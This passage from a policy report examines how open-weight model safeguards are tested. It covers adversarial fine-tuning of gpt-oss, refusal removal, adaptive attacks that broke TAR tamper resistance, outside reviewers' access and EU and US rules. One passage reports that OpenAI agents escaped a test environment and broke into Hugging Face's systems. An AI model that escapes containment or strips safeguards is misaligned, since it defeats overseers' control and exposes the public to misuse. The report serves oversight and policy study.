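OpenAI asked whether an attacker could fine-tune gpt-oss-120b until it reached High in biology or cybersecurity. The company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model had not reached High even with OpenAI's own training methods. OpenAI also assessed marginal risk, the danger that a release adds to what existing models and tools already allow. It concluded that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models, because on most tests some existing open model scored nearly as well.

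Wallace and colleagues caution that the release of gpt-oss may add a small amount of biological capability, and that their estimates are noisy. Some scores have margins of error several points wide, as large as many of the differences between models.

The estimate of how much gpt-oss added to existing open models also changed during the testing. OpenAI at first used mainly DeepSeek R1 as its baseline, and SecureBio's assessment found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking then came out, and OpenAI's follow-up comparisons found them competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that OpenAI had postponed the release, citing safety, and suggests that this could set a precedent for testing open-weight models before publication. Waiting can itself make a marginal-risk test easier to pass. That is legitimate, since a release does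 add less once others have published similar models, but the result then depends on those models as much as on the one being tested.

### Half the biology data, no visible effect

OpenAI had also tried to limit what gpt-oss learned by reusing an earlier filter for hazardous material in the pretraining data and cutting several biology-related datasets roughly in half. To test whether the cut had mattered, Wallace and colleagues removed the refusals from gpt-oss and o4-mini and compared the two. o4-mini is a hosted OpenAI model with similar general ability, and its biology data had not been reduced in this way. gpt-oss did no worse on biology than its general scores would predict, so the cut appears not to have worked.

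This is a weak experiment, because the two models could differ in many other ways. It also tests only the halving, not the effect of the filter for hazardous documents. Still, the result is plausible, because a fact that appears in 200 documents will still appear in about 100 after such a cut, which may be enough for a large model to learn it. The Deep Ignorance filter, which did lower biology scores, was meant to remove every relevant document.

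A developer's statement that it "reduced" biology data is therefore evidence that the model knows less biology only if the developer also reports how the change affected the model's scores.

Wallace and colleagues also infer, more hopefully, that attackers may gain little by training gpt-oss on more biology text, since filtering out half of such text seems to have made no difference. They didn't test this, and they acknowledge that additional pretraining on the filtered-out documents might yield further gains. An attacker with a seven-figure budget could afford that pretraining.

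### Was the comparison fair?

Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss for malicious use but compared it with unmodified rival open models. The comparison therefore overstates the worst-case difference between gpt-oss and a rival by however much the same training would have raised the rival's score. If the training had raised DeepSeek R1 by five points on SecureBio's tests, gpt-oss would have had no lead over it there.

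This error overstates the added risk, so correcting it would strengthen the case for release. OpenAI accepted the error because it couldn't repeat the training on every rival model. But the size of *d* is unknown, so we can't tell from the study how much danger gpt-oss added.

Models with equal test scores can also differ in how dangerous they are. Wallace and colleagues compare models only by their scores, though they acknowledge that ease of use or fine-tuning could matter too. The larger gpt-oss model fits on a single 80-gigabyte chip, and the smaller one runs on machines with 16 gigabytes of memory. A model that matches the best open rival but needs far less hardware makes the same ability available to more people, and the comparison doesn't account for this.

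### Thresholds that nobody outside can check

The absolute argument depends on where High begins, and OpenAI has not published clear criteria for that level. METR (2025), an evaluation group that reviewed the method, reports that OpenAI mentioned internal thresholds set in advance for biology but didn't share them. In the model card, OpenAI gives expert scores and calls some of them indicative thresholds, but doesn't say which ones, or how many, a model would have to exceed.

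Whether a model reaches "expert level" can depend on which expert baseline is used. On tacit knowledge, the fine-tuned gpt-oss beat the expert at the 80th percentile (63%) but fell short of the experts' most common answers (80%), and either baseline is defensible. OpenAI's two documents also differ on the 54% baseline for published protocols, which one describes as the score of an expert at the 80th percentile and the other as the experts' consensus.

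OpenAI says it decides by weighing test results together with threat models, safeguards and other evidence. This is partly reasonable, because most of the tests are harmless stand-ins and no single score marks the point at which a novice could build a weapon. But such a judgment is hard to check when the company making it also wants to release the model. CTC Sentinel (2026), a terrorism journal published at West Point, similarly criticizes developers across the industry for measuring safety privately, against standards they set themselves. OpenAI could have relied on its overall judgment and still published the thresholds that informed it.

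### How the baseline moves

A marginal-risk standard can let risk build up over successive releases, even when every test is accurate. Suppose the best open model scores 50 on some measure of danger, and a developer may publish any model that exceeds the current best by no more than three points. The first release can reach 53, which then becomes the baseline for the next. After seven releases the best open model can score 71, although no release added more than three points. Noisy tests make this buildup easier because they can miss small increases.

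Wallace and colleagues give this warning themselves and say that developers should consider absolute risk too. A fixed limit of 70 in the example would stop the seventh release. Because the actual thresholds are unpublished, outsiders can't tell whether they stay fixed.

gpt-oss soon became a baseline. Meta released Code World Model, an open-weight model for programming, and *CWM* (2025), its technical paper, names gpt-oss-120b as one of three models that represent what was already available. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) concludes that the release was unlikely to add meaningfully to biological or cyber risks. The model generally scored at or below the level of its rivals, so in this case the baseline didn't rise. The example shows only that developers do use one another's releases in this way.

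The best argument for the marginal standard is that withholding a model protects nobody if attackers can download an equally dangerous one, and it deprives researchers and defenders of the model. This is hard to dispute for a single release, as long as the existing model really is as capable and as easy to use. But the argument doesn't establish whether the existing level of risk is acceptable, and the total risk can grow even if every developer makes the argument truthfully. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, adds that developers would need a shared baseline for their comparisons to mean much, and that such baselines are often difficult to establish.

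### What later developers have tested

The UK AI Security Institute recommends worst-case tests with adversarial fine-tuning for open-weight models. Practice since gpt-oss has been mixed. Meta left malicious fine-tuning out of its tests of Code World Model because it assumed that a malicious user wouldn't be an expert in developing language models. This is a poor assumption for public weights, because one expert can modify them and share the result with everyone else. Meta said it intended to include such tests in future.

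Thinking Machines, an American AI company, reported a test closer to OpenAI's. In July 2026 it released Inkling, a model with 975 billion parameters, and Inkling-Small, with 276 billion. According to *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the company fine-tuned versions of both to comply with harmful requests, then ran its own weapons and cyberattack tests on them. The fine-tuned versions provided no new uplift and remained comparable to existing open models. Four outside organizations also tested the models before release, and none found capabilities that would meaningfully increase risk beyond that of existing open models.

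Thinking Machines' published account describes training the models to comply, but not the specialist training that OpenAI added for biology and cybersecurity. This may matter less than it seems, since Wallace and colleagues attribute most of their gains in biology to removing refusals and to browsing. The larger weakness is that Thinking Machines gives no scores for the modified versions, so readers cannot check its conclusion. The company went further than OpenAI in one respect, by also considering whether Inkling's accessibility, ease of customization and ability to handle images and sound would make harmful capabilities easier to use.

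Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) concludes only that the model provides no material uplift beyond what the open-weight ecosystem already offers, and it sets no absolute limit. That ecosystem had changed greatly in the eleven months since the release of gpt-oss. On Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge, gpt-oss-120b had scored 14.9% without tools. Inkling scored 29.7% on the text questions, and GLM 5.2, another open-weight model, scored 40.1%. These scores measure general ability rather than danger, but they show how much a model can now improve on gpt-oss without standing out among open-weight models.

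The same is happening in cybersecurity. In 2025, no model could complete any of OpenAI's emulated network attacks unaided. A year later, TechInformed reported that the open-weight Kimi K3 had completed a simulated network attack in tests by British and American government agencies. The networks were different, so the results aren't directly comparable. Kimi K3 is also still well behind the best closed models. On 41 tasks involving flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser, it never ran code of its choice, while the strongest comparison models did so on an average of 20.

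It is therefore becoming harder to argue, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss, that even the worst case stays below High. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in that family as High in both biology and cybersecurity, including Luna, the cheapest. Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) reports that Inkling-Small and Luna both score 89.5% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. Luna does better on most of the other tests, so the matching score doesn't make Inkling-Small a High model, but comparing it with other open models can't settle whether it is one either.

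Wallace and colleagues write that if progress continues, even small open models may reach High, and that safe releases would then need new approaches, such as methods like TAR that prevent users from training a model for certain tasks. If a worst-case test shows that a modified model would be dangerous, a developer who still wants to release the original model has to show that the modification is hard to make. That requires evidence of tamper resistance, which OpenAI did not need for gpt-oss in 2025.

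## Checks by outsiders before and after release

OpenAI designed and ran the malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss, graded the results and chose what to publish. Outsiders can check such evidence, but a developer's "external review" may mean anything from a few comments on a draft to weeks of attacks on the weights. The value of the review depends on what the outsiders could do, when they did it, and who controlled what they could publish.

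### Four ways to check a claim

| What outsiders do | What they need | Errors they can catch | Errors they usually miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the published report | Nothing more | Vague claims, missing kinds of attack, averages that hide the worst result | Anything the developer left out |
| Review the method | Unpublished details and time with the researchers | Weak attacks and unsuitable tests | Faulty code, lucky runs, selective reporting |
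| Rerun the developer's tests | Weights, code and data | Faulty code, lucky runs, figures nobody can reproduce | Attacks the developer never tried |
| Attack the model freely | All of this, plus a comparison model, computing and time | New attacks that break the safeguard | Attacks that neither side thought of |

Outsiders found different problems with TAR in different ways. A careful reader of the preprint could see that most of its attacks were nearly identical. Qi and colleagues had to rerun the attacks to learn that the order of the data mattered, and had to redesign them to find the gentler start. A review of the written method would probably have missed the problem with the random seeds, because the software silently departed from what the developers intended.

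The retest of TAR came after its developers had published the model. A review before the tests can still improve them, so if a model's weights are about to become public, such a review may do more good than a thorough attack a month later.

### METR's review of gpt-oss

METR reviewed the method used on gpt-oss. It did not fine-tune or attack the model, and it did not judge whether OpenAI should publish the weights.

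According to METR, OpenAI initially supplied an early draft of its paper, a description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts of tests. The results in this material came from o4-mini, the hosted model on which OpenAI had tried out the procedure. METR and the other reviewers could then question the researchers in a session that OpenAI says lasted one hour.

OpenAI also set the scope of the reviewers' recommendations. Each had to concern catastrophic risk, either draw out more of the model's dangerous abilities or add tests, and be feasible for OpenAI within 14 business days using data it could obtain. The time limit fit a release schedule but ruled out slow experiments, however informative. For example, training an unfiltered copy of gpt-oss would have shown what the biology filter had achieved, but could hardly have been done in that time. OpenAI also didn't ask METR to consider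 attackers with more resources than OpenAI's threat model allowed. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own work and publishes the result, which other people then misuse.

METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. It reports that OpenAI counted nine as adopted, but METR's own table adds up to eight. By METR's count, OpenAI followed five of the seven recommendations for drawing out dangerous abilities, but only two of the six for additional tests.

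Several of the changes improved the evidence. One concerned ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find errors in published laboratory protocols. It mattered most of the four biology tests because it was the only one on which OpenAI's o3 had not already beaten the expert baseline. METR asked for more checks on this test. An earlier version had overestimated performance, so OpenAI corrected it and retested all the models. OpenAI also added protocols with deliberate errors to the malicious training data and reported how much of the model's poor performance came from refusals.

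METR had less success with the thresholds for rating a model High. OpenAI kept them private, even when METR raised the matter again after reading the published paper. OpenAI said that it had registered its biology thresholds in advance, but didn't explain the procedure. Registering a threshold in advance is meant to stop a developer from changing it after seeing the results, but outsiders can't verify that it stayed the same without a dated copy. As a practical compromise, METR suggests that the developer may update its thresholds if it shares them with the public or outside reviewers before running any test that relies on them.

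METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI to approve its account before publication. METR says this process didn't change its conclusions, but it removed a passage at OpenAI's request that compared what the published paper and an earlier draft said about the thresholds. OpenAI considers its drafts confidential. The deletion may have been harmless, but it concerned the main remaining disagreement between METR and OpenAI, and readers can't judge its importance.

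OpenAI consulted two other reviewers, SecureBio and Daniel Kang. They and METR made 22 recommendations in total, and OpenAI acted on 11. SecureBio also tested the modified model, so its review went further than METR's. However, OpenAI had done the fine-tuning, so SecureBio's tests could not have revealed whether a better training method would have made the model more dangerous.

### What an attack team needs before release

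The adaptive attacks that broke TAR required people who understood the defense and could change every part of the attack. Before release, only the developer can give outside testers what they need to mount such attacks.

Outside evaluators need the weights, or an equivalent degree of control, to test whether safeguards resist tampering. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three degrees of access. With black-box access, evaluators send the model questions and read its answers. Grey-box access adds some internal data and fine-tuning on the evaluators' own examples. White-box access also lets them inspect all the activations and choose the training objective. UK AISI points out that auditors who see only inputs and outputs can't assess what happens when someone modifies the model. For open-weight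 models, evaluators with less than white-box access simulate an attacker weaker than the real one.

Companies often resist such access because evaluators could leak trade secrets or security information. This concern is much weaker when the developer is about to publish the weights. It still applies to the training data and methods, and to the weights if a bad result might lead the developer to cancel the release. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators could work on the company's premises or through an interface that keeps the weights on the company's servers.

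A team testing a filtered model also needs to know what the filter did. Charnock and colleagues describe a moderate level of disclosure that includes an estimate of how much sensitive material got past the filters, and a fuller one that lets evaluators query the training data. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists what an auditor may need, including training details, source code and "helpful-only" models, which have no refusal training.

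A helpful-only model is a suitable comparison for a safeguard based on refusals. For data filtering, the comparison is an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data, which few outsiders could afford. Training one for gpt-oss-120b would cost another $8.4 million at the price used earlier. A developer could more realistically train two small models, one with the same filter and one without, though the results might not carry over to the full-sized model.

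Computing is easier to provide than time. Forty attacks of the size used on the Deep Ignorance models would take about 17 days on one H100 and a little over two days on eight. More chips don't shorten the time people need to work out why an attack failed and design a better one. Under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of Anthropic's hosted models, had a week or less, and that evaluators with three weeks or less usually lack the time to design new methods or repeat tests that failed.

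Evaluators can sometimes make up for limited access with more queries or computing power. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured this trade-off in three kinds of audit. Extra queries and computing power improved estimates of how differently a classifier treated two groups more than deeper access did. Access to the model's internals was decisive for detecting whether a developer had passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another. None of the three audits involved retraining the audited model. Tampering tests probably depend even more on access, because an evaluator who can only query the model can't retrain it to measure how quickly it relearns.

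The team also needs legal protection, even if the developer offers a bounty for reporting flaws, because its job is to make the model behave in ways the developer's terms may forbid. Casper and colleagues write that many open developers take part in such bounties, but some major ones don't consistently offer a safe harbor (a promise not to take legal action against good-faith researchers). Some also have terms or technical obstacles that hinder this research.

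### Who controls the findings

An unrestricted attack is weak public evidence if the developer can suppress the result. In September 2026, more than 100 researchers and heads of organizations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about evaluators who work inside AI companies. It calls for evaluators to have full editorial control, no payment that depends on their findings, protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and the same access as senior employees who do comparable work. Companies could ask for redactions only for a limited time and to protect specific interests, such as security or critical intellectual property. The deletion from METR's account would be hard to justify under this rule unless it protected such an interest.

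Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said publicly that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI expressed support for editorial independence days later. But two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) said that both companies had privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies have a legitimate fear that evaluators will carry secrets to rivals, but another source told Reuters that the information companies want to protect can overlap with what a reader needs to judge the risk. The companies also choose their evaluators, who may hope for further work.

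A recent investigation at OpenAI shows how tightly a developer can restrict outside researchers. After autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues report that the researchers could address only seven questions agreed beforehand, couldn't query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI redact non-public information. The case didn't involve open weights, but an attack team under the same restrictions could not have tested a claim that safeguards resist tampering.

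Thinking Machines had several outside groups test its open-weight Inkling models. FAR.AI tried to elicit dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and weapons-related science, Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage, and Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users. Using several groups brings in more expertise than a single reviewer could offer. But Thinking Machines, like OpenAI with gpt-oss, says it did the adversarial fine-tuning itself.

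British and American government agencies have already tested the open-weight Kimi K3. Such agencies don't depend on a developer for their income, but they can come under political pressure. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the US Commerce Department's AI testing center had been asked to report informally to a White House office. This suggests that government testers need publication rights and protection from interference as much as private testers do, though it doesn't show that anyone altered a test result.

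### Proving what was in the training data

An attack team can measure how quickly a filtered model relearns, but it can't tell whether the developer left the dangerous documents out. To check this, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed "proof of training data", which is any procedure that lets a developer convince a verifier of which data produced a given set of weights.

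The most rigorous version is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that a computation was carried out correctly without revealing its private inputs. To cover a whole training run, the proof has to verify every weight update. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier system that needed about 15 minutes per training step for VGG-11, an image-recognition network. At that speed, proving a run of 10,000 steps would take about 104 days. They call the approach impractical for large language models with current techniques.

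A developer can save most of this work by proving less. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) separates proofs of every training step from audits that certify only some property of the training or its result. The method of Liang and colleagues is an audit of the finished model:

1. The developer publishes a cryptographic commitment, a short code that fixes the weights without revealing them.
2. The auditor then chooses the test texts, so the developer can't adjust the model to them.
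3. The developer runs the model and proves that the committed weights produce the reported score.

The proof took 131 seconds for the main operations of a model with 13 billion parameters. It certifies a score but doesn't show which data the developer used. It also adds little once the weights are public, because anyone can then run the test directly.

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, come closer to what a filtering claim needs. Their software records a fingerprint of the weights and the data at every training step. It also repeats a random 1% of the steps to check that the recorded data really produce the recorded change. A developer who secretly trains on forbidden text has to falsify the record for those steps. If the repeated steps were the only check, the chance that *k* false steps all escape would be

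(1 − 0.01)ᵏ,

which falls below 5% at 299 steps. The fingerprints make cheating harder still. Afterwards, a verifier can ask whether a particular text was in the training data. In tests on models of up to 2 billion parameters, recording added at most 19% to the training time.

That overhead is low enough to be useful, but the performance tests ran on two GPUs, and Kimi K3 has about 1,400 times as many parameters as the largest model tested. The guarantee also depends on a recording program that runs on the developer's own machines. Liu and Sharma assume the developer can't forge its output or alter it unnoticed, which may be optimistic for a large company with a strong reason to try.

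Queries about particular texts also can't fully verify a claim to have removed a whole subject. A search for a known paper wouldn't find a paraphrase or translation of it, so the verifier would need a good list of everything the filter should have caught. Even a perfect proof of exclusion wouldn't show that the model resists tampering, because the model might relearn the missing information quickly. Casper and colleagues expect proofs of training to be useful for safety only in niche applications, even if researchers make them work at scale.

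### What developers report

Most outside checks start with something the developer has disclosed. In October 2025, Casper and colleagues identified the ten organizations with the most downloads on Hugging Face among those that had released foundation models that year. They read the documentation for each organization's most downloaded model or model family.

| Safety measure | Model families whose documentation mentions it |
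|---|---|
| Curating training data for safety | 6 of 10 |
| Tests under tampering | 1 of 10 (gpt-oss) |
| Training for tamper resistance | 0 of 10 |
| Releasing the model in stages | 0 of 10 |
| Means of tracing modified copies | 0 of 10 |

The six mentions of data curation range from a few sentences for Qwen3 and Gemma 3 to a dedicated section for IBM's Granite 3.3. Some concern data for later safety training, which doesn't keep dangerous knowledge out of pretraining. The survey also covered image and video models that people commonly use to make deepfakes, and found no mention of tampering tests for those models either.

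Casper and colleagues counted mentions without assessing their quality, and they stress that a developer may have used a measure without reporting it. The survey therefore can't show how many developers tested for tampering, but it shows how few gave outsiders anything to check. The lack of reported training for tamper resistance is striking because most research on safeguards added after pretraining concentrates on such training, according to Tse and colleagues.

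Some releases in 2026 have come with more evidence, such as the adversarial fine-tuning of Inkling and Moonshot's comparison of Kimi K3.1 Pro with an unmitigated version. Meta's tests of Code World Model, however, did not include malicious fine-tuning. These are individual cases, and nobody seems to have repeated the full survey. *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that major developers are starting to adopt technical protections for open weights, but that it is uncertain how well these protections work against real attacks.

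### What happens to a model after release

Releasing a model's weights puts its safeguards through a much larger test than any developer could arrange. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that Hugging Face hosts thousands of "uncensored" or "abliterated" models, which are copies whose safeguards someone has deliberately removed. Hundreds of them are versions of gpt-oss.

One altered copy of a model that no longer refuses and still performs well would be enough to refute a claim that the model's refusals survive cheap tampering. An uploader's label saying the refusals are gone isn't enough, because the uploader may have removed only some of them or damaged the model in the process.

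OpenAI, however, claimed that gpt-oss would stay below the High threshold even without its refusals. Hundreds of copies that no longer refuse are consistent with this claim. To refute it, someone would have to show that a modified version reaches High, which is difficult while OpenAI has not published the threshold.

Documented misuse is evidence that people remove safeguards and use the modified models to cause harm. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, and that researchers have found language models fine-tuned for malicious tasks. These cases don't show how much a modified language model would help with a biological weapon, because that depends on other abilities. Download figures measure how widely a model has spread but not what people do with it.

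An absence of reported breaks is harder to interpret. Suppose that an observer initially gives a probability *p* that someone has broken a safeguard, and that a break would become public within a year with probability *d*. After a year of silence, the probability of a break is

*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *p·d*).

If there is a 50% chance that the safeguards can be removed, and a 30% chance that a successful attack would have been made public by now if they can, the absence of reports lowers the first probability only to 41%. If many skilled people are trying and have good reason to publish, so that the chance of a public report is 90%, it falls to 9%. A well-funded bounty with legal protection makes the absence of reports stronger evidence. Without one, the chance of a public report may be low for the attackers who matter most, since someone planning a serious crime is unlikely to upload the modified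 model.

Better ways to trace models would help, but the tools are immature. Casper and colleagues report that fine-tuning a model, merging it with another or storing it at lower precision can erase current watermarks, hidden marks meant to identify a model or its output. Other methods compare the weights of two models to tell whether one descends from the other. Applying them across Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons, and they can't be used on copies that people keep on their own machines.

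The record comes too late for the developer to withdraw the model, but it can still discredit a method before the developer uses it again. A developer can collect some of this evidence earlier by releasing in stages. Casper and colleagues discuss letting users fine-tune a hosted version before publishing the weights, with few restrictions on the data so that the developer sees realistic misuse. If someone breaks the safeguards at that stage, the developer can still cancel the release of the weights. However, a hosted service usually controls the training code, so it might not have allowed the gentler start that defeated TAR. At least one outside team would therefore still need the weights.

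## How regulators could weigh the claims

Developers have mostly decided for themselves whether their evidence justified publishing a model's weights, but governments have begun to set rules for these decisions. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a law firm's guide for businesses, notes that many of these rules don't yet distinguish open-weight models from proprietary ones, and names the European Union as an exception. European rules are the most explicit about tampering, while American laws mostly let developers choose what to test.

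### What the European rules require

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has this status. Open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from some documentation duties. Providers of open-source models with systemic risk must notify the European Commission and take steps to ensure the model's safety and security, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. The Act requires adversarial testing of these models but doesn't say that testers must change the weights. It mentions the potential to remove guardrails only in a recital (an explanatory passage), as one of several factors that affect risk.

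The details are in a voluntary Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* requires safeguards to be robust enough for the planned release when under adversarial pressure, and it names fine-tuning attacks as an example. The more a release decision depends on a safeguard, the more thoroughly the developer has to test it. A company could therefore test refusals lightly if, as OpenAI argued for gpt-oss, the model would be acceptable without them. It would have to test a filtered model much more thoroughly if restoring the missing knowledge would make the model dangerous.

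The Code sets the attacker's effort only indirectly, by requiring testers to be at least as good at drawing out dangerous abilities as the misuse actors in the developer's own risk scenarios. A developer whose scenarios include only hobbyists can choose a low budget, unless the EU's AI Office objects. The Code gives figures for one attacker, a potential thief of the model's weights, described as a group comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. The duty to guard against theft ends once the developer publishes the weights. A regulator could reasonably assume the same resources for someone who retrains the published model, although the Code doesn't require it.

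Independent outsiders must also evaluate the model before release, unless it is about as safe as one already assessed or the developer has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. A developer that found none must allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The developer's report to the AI Office must compare the risk when safeguards are in place with the risk when testers draw out the model's full abilities. The report must also list the foreseeable conditions under which the case for release would no longer hold, and that list could include an expiry date.

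According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission can demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls from 2 August 2026. A recall of an open-weight model would affect only the official download.

The rules on modified versions do little to deter an attacker. According to Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), the European Commission expects anyone who modifies a model using more than a third of its original training compute to take on a provider's duties. The main attack on the Deep Ignorance models used about 0.055% as many tokens as their pretraining, roughly 600 times below that threshold. Compute isn't the only criterion, so a small modification that greatly increases the danger might also trigger those duties. But a person planning a serious crime won't comply with them, and in practice regulators can require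 evidence before release only from the original developer.

### What American laws and official guidance require

California's legislature came closest to making developers responsible for altered copies of their models. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train, along with their "derivatives", including copies that someone else had fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Every attack whose compute is known used far less than that. The original developer would have had to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its derivatives caused or materially enabled mass casualties or comparable harm, and could not have published a model that posed an unreasonable risk of this. The bill required annual outside audits but did not specify the resources an attacker should be assumed to have.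 Courts would probably have had to decide whether a reasonable developer should have expected a particular attack. In his veto message, Newsom mainly criticized the bill's focus on the largest and most expensive models, which he said could give the public a false sense of security.

SB 53, a California disclosure law in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that describes how they assess catastrophic risks, reduce them and use third parties to check the results. Its definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to modify, so it covers open weights, but it doesn't name any tampering test. A developer could comply with a framework that never mentions fine-tuning attacks.

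SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. This could matter for claims of tamper resistance only if they are specific. A court could hardly call the vague model-card sentence in the first worked example false, but it could check the precise version against a single run by an outside party. The law may give cautious developers a reason to stay vague, unless regulators or customers insist on details.

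The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to describe how they tested whether someone could modify a model in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul weakened this requirement by replacing most of the bill with duties modeled on California's. The New York duties take effect in January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 adds independent annual audits of large developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor who checks whether a company followed its own framework will look at tampering only if the framework covers it.

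Federal policy is harder to assess. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions* that the administration had not published the framework by October, so outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered. Thirty days is roughly the same as the 20 business days that the EU Code describes as appropriate for most evaluations. That would be enough time for a first attack on the safeguards if testers received the weights on the first day, but not for several rounds of redesign.

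In September, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that six of them had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by the end of January 2027 and would be an obvious place to require tampering tests for any company that publishes weights.

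Official guidance fills some of the gaps but isn't legally binding. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology warns in NIST AI 800-1, its draft guide to managing the misuse of powerful models, that publishing weights limits a developer's ability to monitor and respond to misuse. The second draft, from January 2025, also recommends judging marginal risk. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for Evaluating Misuse Safeguards of Frontier AI Systems* (2025) sets out a procedure that suits tampering claims well. The developer states what the safeguards have to achieve, describes them, collects evidence, plans further checks after deployment, and then explains why all this is sufficient. The last two steps are difficult for open weights because the developer can't repair them after release.

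### Who has to prove what

The EU puts most of the burden on the developer. The Commission's guidance requires a provider who denies that its model has high-impact capabilities to supply the evidence. Also under the guidance, a dangerous model stays in the systemic-risk category whatever its safeguards, which count only when the provider shows how it manages the risk.

This arrangement makes practical sense because, before release, only the developer has the weights, the training data and the records of its tests. A regulator who had to prove that a safeguard was weak would need to repeat much of the developer's research for every application, probably with less time and fewer staff.

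But nobody can prove that no attack will ever work. If the law puts the burden of proof on developers without saying what would satisfy it, a hostile regulator can always ask for one more test. The law therefore has to tie the burden to a claim with the five parts described at the start. Once a developer has supported such a claim with adequate tests, a challenger should have to produce an attack that succeeds within its terms. This is fair because a successful attack is much easier to check than a long series of failed ones. The regulator also has to be free to reject the terms, for example if they leave out LoRA.

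The developer shouldn't choose the attack budget alone, since it may already know where its safeguard fails. The regulator could publish standard budgets for each kind of harm and revise them as attacks require fewer resources.

A regulator could reject claims that no outsider has tested, discount them, or accept them with a label. Labels are easy to apply and may help customers, but they don't protect anyone from an attacker. Rejection would be too harsh when the model would be acceptable without the safeguard. Where the release depends on the safeguard, however, the record of TAR and RepNoise suggests giving an untested claim very little weight, even if the developer made it in good faith.

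### Comparing a wrongful approval with a wrongful refusal

A regulator can mistakenly approve a model whose safeguard fails or refuse one whose safeguard would have held. A refusal can be reversed later. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes a June 12 order from the US Commerce Department that required a license before any foreign person could use two of Anthropic's hosted models. Anthropic couldn't verify its users' nationalities in real time, so it shut both models off for all customers until July 1. Whether or not the order was justified, the government could impose it and then undo it, but it could have done neither if the weights had been published.

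A refusal deprives researchers and businesses of a model they could have studied and adapted, and after a year's delay the model may be obsolete. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports that 235 companies defended open weights in a letter of July 2026, arguing that closed models aren't inherently safe because they can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied in a statement on the company's website that broad access doesn't necessarily help defenders more than attackers. He fears that in biology a capable model might quickly help someone weaponize a virus, while a defense would take years even in the best case. The balance may well differ between subjects. Openness is easier to defend in cybersecurity than in biology because a software company can often patch a flaw in days.

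The comparison can be written down. Let *p* be the probability that the safeguard fails within the chosen budget, *G* the benefit of publishing a model whose safeguard holds, and *L* the net loss to be expected if it fails. *L* already allows for the chance that nobody misuses the model. Publishing is better than refusing if

(1 − *p*) · *G* > *p* · *L*, i.e. if *p* < *G* / (*G* + *L*).

If the loss is twice the benefit, the regulator can accept a failure probability of up to 33%. If it is 20 times the benefit, the limit is just under 5%.

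The regulator can also wait for another test. Suppose that the test finds an existing weakness with probability *d*, never condemns a sound safeguard, and causes a delay that costs *D*. Testing first is better than publishing at once if

*p* · *d* · *L* > *D*.

The second formula accounts for the irreversibility of releasing the weights. A test is valuable because the regulator can still act on the result, so it loses most of its value once the weights are out. The formula justifies a delay only if someone uses the time to attack the model. Otherwise, *d* is zero and the delay has only drawbacks.

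None of these quantities is easy to estimate, and *L* will often be the most disputed. *L* is smaller if attackers can already get the same help from another public model. If two people write down their estimates, they can at least see whether they disagree about the safeguard or the harm.

### An imagined application

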